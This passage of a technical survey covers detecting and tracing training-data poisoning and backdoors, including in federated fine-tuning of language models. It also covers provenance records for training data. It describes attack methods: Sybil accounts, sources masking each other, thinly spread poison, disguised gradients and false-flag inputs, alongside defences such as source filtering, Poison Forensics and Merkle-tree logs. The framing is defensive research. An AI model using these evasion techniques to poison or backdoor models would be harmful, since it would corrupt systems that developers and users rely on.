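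These corruptions were crude, and nobody designed them to evade the method. The classifiers were also linear, using image features from a pretrained network. This avoids a problem with large neural networks, which can make any two sources look completely different. A developer of a large model might similarly filter sources with a simpler model, but the simpler model may be unable to detect poison that only the large one would learn.

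### Tests on large language models

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a large language model centrally, with and without each source, to decide which sources to drop. The survey *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists filtering by source as a promising direction and warns that reliable sources are hard to establish and good data is scarce.

The closest tests come from federated learning, in which several organisations, called clients, train on their own data and send only model updates to a central server, so each client is a separate source. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B this way, with some clients training on harmful conversations. In one pair of datasets, the model's score on a rule-based safety test fell from 90.8 with no malicious clients to 60.8 when 20% of clients were malicious and 51.7 when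 30% were.

When 30% of clients were malicious, the best of seven older defences raised the score to 61.7. Tao and colleagues did much better with a simple classifier that inspects each client's update and gives suspicious ones less weight. Its three versions scored between 84.4 and 91.9. However, the server must first train the classifier on updates labelled benign or malicious, which requires examples of the attack. The classifier may therefore miss a new kind of poison. The with-and-without test, by contrast, requires only a measure of the harm, not a description of the attack.

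### Sybil attacks and how finely to divide sources

An attacker who opens many accounts (a Sybil attack) can defeat source filtering without having a majority. Suppose one device's poison lowers accuracy by several points. If the attacker sends the same poison through 50 accounts, removing any one account leaves 98% of the poison. Measured on 300 trusted examples, accuracy can change only in steps of a third of a percentage point, so the test would probably show no change and all 50 accounts would stay.

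A defender can instead group data by something that is harder to fake or that the accounts share. Baracaldo and colleagues mention device, firmware version, location, user account, timestamp, or a combination, and their patent application adds network addresses. Grouping by registration time would put fifty accounts that registered in the same hour into one group, and removing that group would reveal the damage. This would not help if the attacker spread the registrations over a year.

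Larger groups contain more honest data, so the developer loses more with each false alarm. Very small groups have too little effect to measure, even if the whole group is poisoned. For data with many sources, Baracaldo-Angel and colleagues suggest picking 10 to 20 groups at random, training on them with and without the group under test, and averaging over several repeats. If groups are equal in size, the tested group then makes up roughly 5% to 9% of the data instead of a negligible share. In their patent application, they also replace the rule of dropping a source whenever accuracy improves without it. They measure how much accuracy changes for legitimate groups in 20 trials, and flag a source only if its effect exceeds the average by more than one standard deviation.

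*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced another approach, FoolsGold, which counters Sybils by giving less weight to clients whose updates are unusually alike. In Tao and colleagues' language-model test, where the malicious clients were not specifically Sybils, FoolsGold scored 53.3, barely above the 51.7 for no defence.

### Sources that cover for each other

The version without trusted data prevents a source from affecting its own evaluation, but another source can still affect that evaluation. Baracaldo-Angel and colleagues give an example with two compromised devices and the same kind of honest points as before. Device A adds 40 points at *x* = 5 and device B adds 40 at *x* = 2.5, all falsely labelled 0. Together they move the model's boundary to 4.54.

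When the developer tests device A, it removes the device's points from both the training and evaluation sets, and the boundary moves back towards zero. Device B's points in the evaluation set are now on the other side of the boundary. The model classifies them correctly, but these predictions count as mistakes because the points' labels are wrong. Accuracy falls from 89% to 78%, so device A appears honest. By placing its points differently, device B can also make an honest device look poisoned.

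In the simulation, the test still caught device B. The patent application proposes repeating the earlier tests whenever a device is dropped, so that device A is retested without device B's protection. This raises the number of tests for *k* devices from about *k* to about *k*², or from 100 to 10,000 for 100 devices. Starting with the devices whose points are nearest the shifted boundary should reduce the work. The application doesn't prove that retesting would work against a larger group whose members all protect one another.

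A trusted evaluation set prevents this trick, but two sources can still supply the same poisoned data, so that removing only one of them has little effect. Baracaldo and colleagues propose but do not test a variant that starts from a model trained on trusted data and adds each untrusted source on its own, so that no other untrusted source can mask its effect. The distances in Konstantinov and Lampert's method have the same advantage.

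### Hacked sources and thinly spread poison

An honest source may be hacked, and even a protected provenance record would correctly name it as the origin of the poison. Source filtering can handle this because it tests the data rather than the provider's reputation. If a sensor starts sending mostly poison, it should fail the test. The developer can group the data by device and month to avoid losing years of good readings from before the break-in. The hack is much more dangerous if the source supplied the trusted set, because the developer would then be testing the other sources against poisoned examples.

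Filtering becomes much harder if a compromised source mixes a little poison into good data. The IBM experiments didn't cover this case, since their compromised devices sent only poison. A backdoor can also pass the accuracy test, even when all of its poison comes from one source, because it hardly affects accuracy on ordinary examples. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments could pass for this reason.

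In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the extreme case in which every client is honest but has unknowingly collected some poisoned data. In their tests, a backdoor began to appear when about 2% of each client's data was poisoned, and it was strong at around 10%. Dropping every client with poisoned data is useless in this case because it would remove all of them.

Keeping the clients separate made detection harder because each had too few examples for the detector to reliably tell poisoned data from clean data. Zhao and colleagues had ten clients each run an existing detector on their own data, 10% of which was poisoned. With a Llama model and one type of trigger, the detector found only 49% of the poisoned examples, and the backdoor still worked 86% of the time.

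Their own method computes a gradient for each example and looks for patterns typical of backdoors. Each client groups its examples by these patterns and sends the server a summary of its main group, not the data itself. The server then compares the summaries from all clients. Across four datasets, the method found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the backdoor's success to almost zero. When poison is thinly spread, a developer therefore needs to test individual examples, and can also filter by source to catch wholly malicious clients.

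### Rare but honest sources

A source that covers an unusual subject can look like a bad source. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* gives an example with ten honest clients, each holding images of a different handwritten digit, and five malicious ones. RONI scored each client using 10,000 validation images that covered all the digits evenly. All five malicious clients and nine of the ten honest ones got negative scores, which mean rejection. Training on a single digit does make a model worse at the others, but the ten honest clients together would be what the developer needs.

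Testing a source by removing it from the full dataset is less likely to make this mistake. If one client supplies the only images of the digit 7, a model trained without them fails on every 7 in the trusted set, which shows the client's value as long as that set contains enough sevens. The test doesn't protect a legal archive or a minority language that is missing from the trusted set, and weighting sources by distance would penalise it too. A similar difficulty arises with large language models, since honest clients' updates can also differ substantially, as *FedLNS* (2026) notes.

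Removing annotators can also change the overall judgements in a dataset. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined annotators who rated how harmful texts were, a kind of judgement developers use to train models to refuse requests. In small samples, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and made the average rating harsher. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so the filter wasn't simply removing an identifiable group of bad workers. Developers who drop annotators need to check how the verdicts change, even when there is no attack.

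### The cost of retraining

Source filtering takes less compute than RONI, but it still needs about one training run per source. That is easy for a small classifier with ten sensors but infeasible for a language model trained on a million web domains, and rechecking for collusion would multiply the compute again.

Training models on random subsets of the data can reduce the computation needed to estimate each source's effect. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) does this by treating the inclusion of a source like a treatment in a randomised trial. Each model is trained on many sources, so a single training run provides evidence about all of them. But the choice of subsets affects how many poisoned examples the method finds and how many clean ones it wrongly blames, so saving computation can make the filter less reliable.

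A developer can also act after training by using the dataset tags that Mo and colleagues trained into their models. The tags let the developer make a model refuse answers associated with a chosen dataset, without retraining. The dataset's influence remains in the model's weights, and the refusals work only where the model assigns the right tag.

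## Working back from a trained model to the data behind its behaviour

A poisoned source can pass every filter, and the developer may learn about it only when the deployed model does something wrong. The developer then has to work back from one bad output to the training data responsible. Some methods estimate whether the output would have changed without certain data, which is evidence that the data caused it. Others can show only that the developer used a text, or that a training text resembles the output. Most methods identify individual examples, so the developer still needs a provenance record to find out who provided them.

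### Discarding innocent data until the poison is left

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from a single misclassification, such as a model labelling a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. The paper assumes that the attacker controls at most half of the training data and that the investigator has the model and the full training set.

Nobody can test every possible subset of a large dataset. Testing examples one at a time can miss poison that works only in bulk, as it did with RONI. Shan and colleagues therefore test large groups:

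1. For each training example, compute the gradient that would push the model towards giving every class the same probability. This approximates how the model's last layer would change if the model unlearned the example.
2. Sort the examples into two clusters by these gradients. Poisoned examples that serve the same attack tend to have similar gradients.
3. Make the model unlearn one cluster, by fine-tuning it to give equal probabilities on that cluster and the original labels on all other data.
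4. Run the altered model on the bad input. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, discard the cluster as innocent.
5. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when no cluster can be discarded.

In one test on CIFAR-10, the model's average loss on the attacker's chosen label was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. After the model unlearned an innocent cluster, the loss fell to 0.02, a probability of about 98%, because poison now made up a larger share of what the model had learned. After it unlearned a poisoned cluster, the loss rose to 6.91, a probability of about 0.1%. The gap is large enough that a rough substitute for retraining can tell the clusters apart.

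The team tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering photographs, faces and malware, with 1,000 misclassifications for each. Precision, the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, was between 98.4% and 99.8%. Recall, the share of the poison that the method flagged, was between 96.8% and 99.9%. The work took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. Most of the poison that the method missed had little effect. In a face-recognition attack with eyeglasses as the trigger, removing the missed examples lowered the attack's success by 0.08%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples lowered it by 1.02%.

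These results are good evidence that a group of examples caused a behaviour, but 99% precision may still be too low for accusing anyone. In the ImageNet backdoor test, about 10% of 1.28 million images were poisoned and precision was 99.1%, so the method would have flagged roughly 1,150 clean images. If the images came from 1,000 photographers, many of them would have had a clean image flagged. An investigator with source labels could count each provider's flagged examples and ignore providers with only one or two.

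Shan and colleagues also tried to defeat their own system, giving the attacker full knowledge of it. They disguised the poison so that its gradients looked more like those of clean data, split it into two groups, combined two triggers in one input, and added harmless "helper" examples to fill the gap between the clusters. Trying to evade the system mostly ruined the attack. Disguising the poison in a face-recognition dataset cut the attack's success from 99.5% to 28.3%, and precision was still 95.9%. With 10,000 helper examples, precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1% and the attack's success fell to 21%. The paper's overview gives the largest loss from any countermeasure as under 4%, but this one is 5.7 percentage points. Outside attackers may do better, since new defences for neural networks are routinely broken soon after release, as Shan and colleagues point out.

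The method hasn't been shown to work at the scale of a language model. The image backdoors poisoned 10% of the data by default, a far larger share than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Splitting the data into two clusters might not isolate such a small group. The unlearning step also fine-tunes the model on the whole training set.

An attacker might also craft an input that leads the investigator to an innocent provider's data, which Shan and colleagues call a "false flag" attack. An investigator might also blame poison for an ordinary error. To check for this, they test whether unlearning each of the first two clusters weakens the wrong answer. If both do, they conclude that poison was not the cause. The check was right in all 2,500 cases they tried, which were ordinary mistakes and inputs that an attacker had altered after training. They didn't test a deliberate false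 flag. Clustering finds the examples, but showing who supplied them requires tamper-resistant metadata. Shan and colleagues conclude that nobody can assign blame without reliable provenance records, and that a person should confirm the finding before any lasting decision.

### Scores from gradients

Another group of methods scores every training example by its effect on one output. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate how the model's loss on an output would change if the developer removed one example and retrained. The calculation needs the inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the model. In Shan and colleagues' tests, influence functions had less than 69% precision and recall on a CIFAR-10 backdoor, and on ImageNet the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

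Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed a simpler method called TracIn. It follows the loss on the chosen output through training and credits each change to the example that the training program was using at the time. For a training example *z* and an output *z*′, the score is

TracIn(*z*, *z*′) = Σ *η*ₜ ∇ℓ(*w*ₜ, *z*′) · ∇ℓ(*w*ₜ, *z*)

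The sum covers every step *t* that used *z*. Here *w*ₜ is the model's weights at that step, *η*ₜ is the step size, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that helps the model fit *z* also makes the output *z*′ more likely, and the score is positive.

In a simple example, a model has a single weight *w*, which is also its prediction, and its loss is ½(*w* − target)². The weight starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the output under investigation is 1. The developer trains on example A, with a target of 1, and then on example B, with a target of −0.5.

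| Example | Weight before the step | Gradient for the example | Gradient for the output | TracIn score | Actual fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.054 | −0.056 |

Example A moved the model towards the output and B moved it away. Pruthi and colleagues call examples like A proponents and examples like B opponents. The scores differ slightly from the actual changes because the formula approximates the loss as a straight line over each step, and the difference shrinks as the steps get smaller.

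Real training uses many examples in each step, and replaying every step would take too long. The practical version therefore adds up the gradient products at a few saved copies of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this shortcut may make the scores less accurate.

Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 wrong labels, then ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. More than 80% of the wrong labels were in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions. This is useful for cleaning data, but the test doesn't measure an image's influence on the model's output for other inputs.

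Evidence from language models is less encouraging. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies which found that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when developers remove or reweight the data. *Under the Influence* (2026) adds that a high score may come from a feature that is only correlated with the one an investigator cares about. For instance, a page could score highly for a false medical claim because it is written in the same style as the claim. Gradient scores are meant to measure cause, but an investigator should treat them as leads until someone retrains the model without the top-ranked examples.

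*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several attribution methods and report the one that supports their claim. In a dispute between a developer and a provider, both sides would have reason to do this, so they would need to agree on the method before seeing any scores.

### One list of training data

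Gradient scores still rely on the single-dataset assumption. The investigator computes them for a fixed list of examples, so if the list leaves out the poisoned page, some other page will rank highest. Influence functions also use a matrix averaged over all the training examples, so a page's score can change if the developer adds or removes other providers' data.

The practical version of TracIn can also give a high score to an example that the developer never trained on, because it needs only the saved models and the example. Pruthi and colleagues accept this and interpret such a score as the influence the example would have had. A high score is therefore not evidence that the developer used the example. An investigator who scored a rival's website this way might find high influence for pages that were never in the training set.

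Source labels make it possible to add up the scores of each provider's examples, but a provider's total can be badly misleading when another provider supplied the same content. This applies even to TracIn, although in its exact form the scores of all examples add up to the total fall in loss during training.

Suppose providers A and B each supply a copy of the same example, with a target of 1, to the single-weight model, and the step size is 0.5. Training on A's copy moves the weight from 0 to 0.5, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125. Training on B's copy then moves the weight to 0.75, and the loss falls to 0.031.

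| Measure | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss while the model trained on this copy | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| Rise in loss if the developer had left out this copy alone | 0.094 | 0.094 |

The two copies are identical, but A gets four times as much credit because its copy came first. Without A's copy, B's would have produced most of the reduction in loss. The removal measure gives both providers the same value, but the two values add up to only 0.188, while leaving out both copies would raise the loss by 0.469. With more copies or longer training, removing any one copy would change the loss so little that every provider would appear innocent, as Sybil accounts can in source filtering. Pruthi and colleagues make the same criticism of influence functions.

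The practical version of TracIn ignores the order of the data, so it would score the two copies equally. That is fairer to A, but the total for either provider still doesn't predict what removing its data would do. To predict that, an investigator has to find the duplicates and test them together. The deduplication and lineage records from data processing are the natural place to look for them.

### Sharing the credit between providers

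Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced in 2019, is a more principled way to divide credit. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory. A provider's value is how much the model improves when that provider's data is added to the training set, averaged over every possible order of adding the providers one at a time.

Of the two providers with identical copies, whichever joins first improves the loss by 0.375, and the other improves it by 0.094. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of 0.234, and the two values add up to the full improvement of 0.469. The method can treat a provider's whole collection as one unit, so it can value providers directly. These values are causal evidence averaged over many hypothetical training sets, but they don't measure the effect of removing one provider from the actual set.

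The division still depends on how the developer defines a source. If provider A submits its example through two accounts, there are three identical copies with equal values, and A gets two thirds of the credit instead of half. If credit determines payment, providers can earn more by opening extra accounts, which is a Sybil attack. An attacker can also use extra accounts to reduce the share of blame assigned to each one.

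Computing exact Shapley values also requires a separate training run for every possible combination of providers, or about a million runs for twenty providers. Practical methods sample only some of these combinations, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) groups Data Shapley with other methods that retrain on random subsets.

In-Run Data Shapley, published by Jiachen Wang and colleagues in 2025, avoids retraining by computing scores during a single training run. According to *TRACEPROP* (Nautival, 2026), it needs the evaluation data before training starts. It therefore suits a developer who wants to know which providers improve performance on a standard test, but not an investigation, where nobody knows the bad output in advance. The developer could replay training from saved copies of the model, but would lose much of the reduction in computation that comes from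 avoiding retraining.

### Keeping the gradients as a record

Traceprop, the system that Nautival describes, compresses each example's gradient during the training step and stores it with the name of the file that the example came from. Training already computes the information needed for this and normally discards it. To investigate an output later, a developer computes the output's gradient and compares it with the stored ones, without another pass over the training data.

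Nautival added 2.6% to the time taken to fine-tune a language model with one billion parameters, compared with 10.7% for the fastest setting of LogIX, an existing tool. With 6.9 billion parameters, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%. Both tests used LoRA fine-tuning, which updates few weights, so they don't show how much time would be added to pretraining.

The accuracy of the scores is much less certain. The standard test is to train many models on random subsets of the data and check how well the scores predict each model's output. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking, Traceprop scored 0.641 on a small transformer and LogIX scored 0.639. On a pretrained model with 160 million parameters, both scored about 0.07, too low to distinguish from noise. Nautival suggests that any one fine-tuning example affects a pretrained model so little that the effect is almost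 too small to measure.

Traceprop's scores also did not beat other methods in the security tests. They were no better at finding examples with wrong labels than ranking examples by the size of their gradients. Comparing the model's internal representations of the examples worked better for finding planted backdoors than every version of the gradient scores.

Traceprop can also combine its scores by source. Nautival tested this on four tabular datasets, such as loan and court records, where each source was a table or type of record that supplied certain columns. Traceprop beat a simpler method on three of the datasets, ranking the right source first in 57% to 67% of cases, and did slightly worse on the fourth. Because these sources each supplied only part of every row, the result is weak evidence of how well Traceprop would identify providers who supply whole examples, such as websites.

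A stored gradient with a file name is evidence that the developer used the example, provided that nobody falsified the log. The score calculated from that gradient is only an estimate of how much the example influenced the model's behaviour. Some systems log the scores in a tamper-evident form, which reveals later changes but doesn't make the scores more accurate.

### Models that name their own data

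Mo and colleagues train the model to name a dataset using the tags described at the start, which avoids gradient scores. They train on each question and answer both unchanged and with a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Training minimises the sum of the losses on these two forms, with a weight that sets how much the tags matter.

The tests covered two stages of training and five datasets, on subjects such as invented authors, medical advice and harmful requests. With Qwen-3-8B as the base model, the tags were right 95.7% of the time on average, about the same as with Llama-3-8B. The weakest results were on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. There, the Llama version was right 84.8% of the time and a small external classifier was right 92.1% of the time. Mo and colleagues think answers to these questions have few features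 that identify the dataset.

Mo and colleagues also tried smaller units, with a separate tag for each of 199 invented authors and 14 kinds of harmful content. The tags remained more accurate than the text-matching methods used for comparison. If each invented author had been a real data provider, the tags would in effect have identified providers. Mo and colleagues say it is unknown whether this would work with millions of overlapping sources.

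To show that the tags reflect what the model learned and not just its writing style, they converted two of the datasets to multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers. The tags remained accurate, while the external methods did much worse. But a single letter gives an external method almost nothing to match, whereas the tagged model also processes the question and could still be choosing the tag by recognising the question's subject.

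A test with answers that combine two sources makes this explanation more likely. Mo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once. Llama-3-8B succeeded on 99.6% of questions, although only 30.1% of its answers were correct. In most cases, then, the model produced the right source tags for a question it answered wrongly. The scoring was also lenient, because it did not penalize extra wrong tags.

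The tags are therefore evidence of resemblance to a dataset. If poison in a medical dataset changed the model's answers about cooking, the tag would probably name the cooking dataset. Testing for cause would mean retraining without the tagged dataset and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Mo and colleagues also mention tag spoofing, in which someone fine-tunes a model to give false tags. Because the tags have to be part of training, the method can't help with a model that already exists.

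### Matching the output against the training text

If the training data is public, an investigator can search it for the words that the model wrote. OLMoTrace does this for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data is open. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built an index of all 4.6 trillion tokens that one of the models trained on, in 3.2 billion documents. The system works in five steps:

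1. Find the longest passages in the model's answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the passages that are least likely by chance, given how common their words are. An answer of 458 tokens, the average length in the tests, keeps at most 23.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

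The index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. The longest match for any part of the answer is therefore next to where that part would fit in the list, so the program can find it with one lookup instead of reading the whole corpus. The most demanding steps took 4.5 seconds per answer on average.

OLMoTrace also shows the original web address for most pretraining documents, so users can often get from an output to at least the website of a matching document. For example, when a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the system found pages with the same words. Liu and colleagues warn against treating these documents as causes of the output or as support for it. The model may have learned the fact from pages that put it differently, and thousands of pages may contain the same phrase.

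Two other papers show how much word-for-word matching can miss. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) looked for the source of program code after renaming its variables. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens but often failed to rank the true source first for longer ones, because each renamed variable broke the match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements. About 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% were in the decision, the part an investigator would most want to explain.

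A match shows that the training set contained those words, but only because the developer has published the training set. As evidence about the model, it shows only a resemblance. Searching for matches can still be very useful after a poisoning attack. An investigator who knows the trigger could search the index for it and find every document that contains it, including any innocent ones. For the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, this would be much easier than computing gradients for the whole corpus. A search would find nothing useful for a trait carried by sequences of numbers, because no particular text reveals the trait.

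### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Most developers of large models don't publish their training data. An outsider who wants to know whether a developer used a particular text can try membership inference, which usually involves checking whether the model predicts the text unusually well. This is a sign that the text was in the training data, but it doesn't show whether the text affected any particular output.

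An auditor has to decide how well a model must predict a text for that to count as a sign that the text was used in training. Some unused texts will pass any threshold, and the share that do is the false-positive rate. The auditor needs to know this rate to judge how strong the evidence is. Suppose a test flags 3% of used articles and 1% of unused ones. If the auditor starts with even odds that an article was used, a flag raises the probability to 75%, which is weak support for an accusation. If the false-positive rate were 3% instead, a flag would leave the probability at 50%.

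Measuring it requires a comparison set of texts that resemble the suspect ones but that the developer certainly didn't use. A newspaper could take articles that it published after the developer finished training the model, but these mention new people and events, so the model would predict them less well even if it had never seen the older articles. The test might then detect an article's age instead of its use in training. Older articles would be a fairer comparison, but the newspaper can't know that they are unused, since other sites may have copied them.

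A provider can avoid this problem by writing 100 versions of a meaningless sentence in advance, publishing one at random and keeping the other 99 secret. If the model later assigns the published version the highest probability of the 100, that is evidence it trained on the sentence, because a model that hadn't would do so only 1% of the time. Mo and colleagues mention similar work in which researchers plant markers in data to detect its use. However, a quality filter may remove the sentence, and the method can't help with anything published before the provider started using it.

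Open models allow fairer tests, because researchers know exactly which documents the developer used. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports a controlled study of OLMo 2. Results on language models have been modest even in favourable conditions. In *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), Jamie Hayes and colleagues trained many models with up to a billion parameters, to compare models trained on a text with models that weren't. In realistic settings, the attacks scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An outside auditor of a commercial model can't train such comparison models on the developer's data, and would probably do worse.

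A provider with many texts is in a better position. With 1,000 articles, the newspaper should expect the same hypothetical test to flag about ten if the developer used none of them and about 30 if the developer used them all. If the articles are independent of one another, chance would normally change the first number by only about three. A test that is weak for single articles can therefore be strong for a whole source, but only if the newspaper has measured the false-positive rate properly.

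Even then, the test shows only that the developer used the text, not who supplied it. The newspaper would get the same result if the developer had collected only an aggregator's copies of the articles.

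## Records of training data that an outsider can check

A newspaper that suspects a developer of using its articles could ask to see the developer's records. A good record would settle more than a statistical test on the finished model, but the newspaper would be relying on the party it suspects. Several techniques let an outsider check a record without simply trusting whoever wrote it. There are four claims that such a record might support:

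- The file is unchanged since someone recorded it.
- A particular source supplied it.
- The developer trained this model on it.
- The developer trained the model on nothing else.

A developer that licensed 1,000 articles from a newspaper needs the first three claims to show that it used them. It needs the fourth to show that it didn't also copy another 50,000 from the newspaper's website. The table shows the most that each technique can establish.

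| Technique | File unchanged | Source supplied it | Model trained on it | Nothing else used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | Yes | No | No | No |
| Signed description of the dataset | Yes | Identifies the signer | Developer's word | Developer's word |
| Tamper-evident training log | Yes, once logged | Developer's word | Developer's word | No |
| Training inside a secure enclave | Yes | Identifies the key holder | Yes, for work done inside | Yes, for work done inside |
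| Rerunning parts of the training | Yes | No | Strong evidence | Only large additions show |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Yes | Developer's word | Yes | Yes, from the starting model onwards |

### Signatures and manifests

A hash published before training is enough for the first claim, but the second also needs a signature. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes a system at Microsoft called VAMP. The creator of a dataset writes and signs a manifest, a short metadata file that includes hashes of the data and labels. Before training, the developer verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the manifest. A certificate authority confirms who owns the signing key, as it does for secure websites.

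VAMP also writes each manifest, or its hash, to a public ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed. The ledger establishes the order in which manifests appeared, which a signature alone can't do because the signer may have set its clock wrong on purpose.

For a large dataset, the creator can hash consecutive chunks separately, or hash each training batch so the program can check each batch as it loads. Hashing batches is awkward because developers usually choose the batch size by experiment, and each possible size needs its own set of hashes.

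Manifests can record lineage too. A decompressed dataset's manifest can point to the compressed file's manifest, and a fine-tuned model's manifest can point to the base model's. An auditor can follow these pointers back to the original sources if every party along the way wrote a manifest.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose standard attaches signed histories to photographs and videos, has adapted this approach to datasets and models. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends storing a dataset's signed history, called a manifest, in a separate "sidecar" file because most dataset formats have no room for one. If a dataset is spread over many files, the manifest lists their addresses and hashes. A fine-tuned model's manifest lists the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as "ingredients", and each checkpoint's manifest can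 list the previous checkpoint and the data used since.

The system that Stokes and colleagues propose for preventing data poisoning protects only against changes made after the creator signs the data. It covers an insider who edits the stored dataset, but not an attacker who poisoned a web page before the crawler copied it. Stokes and colleagues point out that statistical poison detectors produce false positives and false negatives. A hash comparison produces practically none of either, but it detects only whether the data changed after signing.

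Listing a dataset as an ingredient of a model doesn't prove the third claim either, because the developer writes the list and could sign a manifest for a dataset it never used.

### Merkle trees

A list of hashes grows with the dataset. At 32 bytes per hash, a billion documents need 32 gigabytes of hashes, and a newspaper would have to download them all to check one article against the signed list. A Merkle tree reduces this to a single published hash and a short proof for each article. For eight records, the developer builds the tree as follows:

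1. Hash each record, which gives *h*₁ to *h*₈.
2. Hash these in neighbouring pairs. *h*₁ and *h*₂ together give *h*₁₂, and the other pairs give *h*₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈.
3. Hash the results in pairs again, which gives *h*₁₂₃₄ and *h*₅₆₇₈.
4. Hash those two together. The result is the root, which the developer publishes.

To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the developer supplies three hashes: *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. The newspaper hashes its own copy of record 3, then hashes the result with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄. Hashing that with *h*₁₂ gives *h*₁₂₃₄, and hashing that with *h*₅₆₇₈ gives a root. If this root matches the published one, record 3 was in the tree when the developer published the root. Faking a match would require finding two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for a function such as SHA-256.

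Each doubling of the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A tree for 2³⁰ records, or about 1.07 billion, therefore needs a proof of 30 hashes, which is 960 bytes.

### A log for every example

A Merkle root can protect a record of the training run as well as a list of files. In January 2026, Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, introduced FG-Trac, which writes five logs:

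- a coded identifier for the person each example came from;
- whether the example went into the training, validation or test set;
- for models that combine several kinds of data, such as brain scans and patient details, how much weight each kind received;
- an estimate of how much each training example contributed to chosen predictions;
- the times, model versions and main events of the run.

FG-Trac periodically builds a Merkle tree over the new entries and writes the root, but not the entries, to a blockchain. Someone who asks about their own data receives the relevant entries with Merkle proofs, and can check that nobody has changed them since the root was written.

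The amount that logging slowed training varied widely between tests. On the 60,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10, logging lengthened each pass through the data from 9.31 to 9.47 seconds, less than 2%. Each pass took 2.5 times as long on a set of brain scans from 871 people, and 2.9 times as long on a set from 582 people. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the tests.

These datasets are tiny by current standards, but storage, at least, should remain manageable for larger ones. The CIFAR-10 logs took up 1.2 gigabytes after 100 passes, or about 200 bytes per image per pass. At that rate, logs for a billion documents read once would take up about 200 gigabytes.

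The contribution scores are a bigger obstacle. They use a version of TracIn that compares gradients at saved checkpoints, so the computation grows with the number of examples, weights, predictions and checkpoints multiplied together. In one demonstration, a participant in an ADHD study learned that their record had helped the model on 22 other people and hurt it on 36, with a net influence of 7,486.968. The participant can use a Merkle proof to check that this score has not been altered, but not to tell whether it is a good estimate.

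FG-Trac's coded identifiers also give less privacy than they appear to, because each is a plain SHA-256 hash of the user's identifier. Nobody can reverse the hash directly, but anyone can hash a guess and compare. If the identifiers were ten-digit phone numbers, a computer that tried a billion a second could try them all in ten seconds. Email addresses and patient numbers are similarly easy to guess. An attacker would first need a copy of the logs, which FG-Trac encrypts. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret number, would protect users even if the logs leaked, as long as that number stayed secret.

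More basically, the system depends on an honest operator. If the developer trains on an extra file with logging switched off, the Merkle tree will contain no record of that file. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining their logs with trusted hardware.

### Training inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor where even the computer's owner can't read or alter what a program does. The processor can also prove to an outsider which program it loaded, which is called remote attestation. With Intel's SGX enclaves, the outsider checks that the initial code and data match a known hash, as *Citadel* (2021) explains. Somebody still has to read the code, because it could be malicious. *Citadel* gives the example of a malicious model owner whose program compresses users' private data and leaks it through a permitted channel.

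An IBM team used enclaves to keep track of who supplied which example, and Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018), in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*, describe the result. CalTrain is for organisations such as hospitals that want to train a joint model without showing one another their data:

1. Each participant checks the enclave's attestation and sends it a secret key.
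2. The participant encrypts its examples with that key and uploads them.
3. The enclave decrypts them and discards anything that fails an authenticity check, such as data from unregistered senders.
4. After training, a second enclave stores four items for each example: a fingerprint, the label, the source and a hash.

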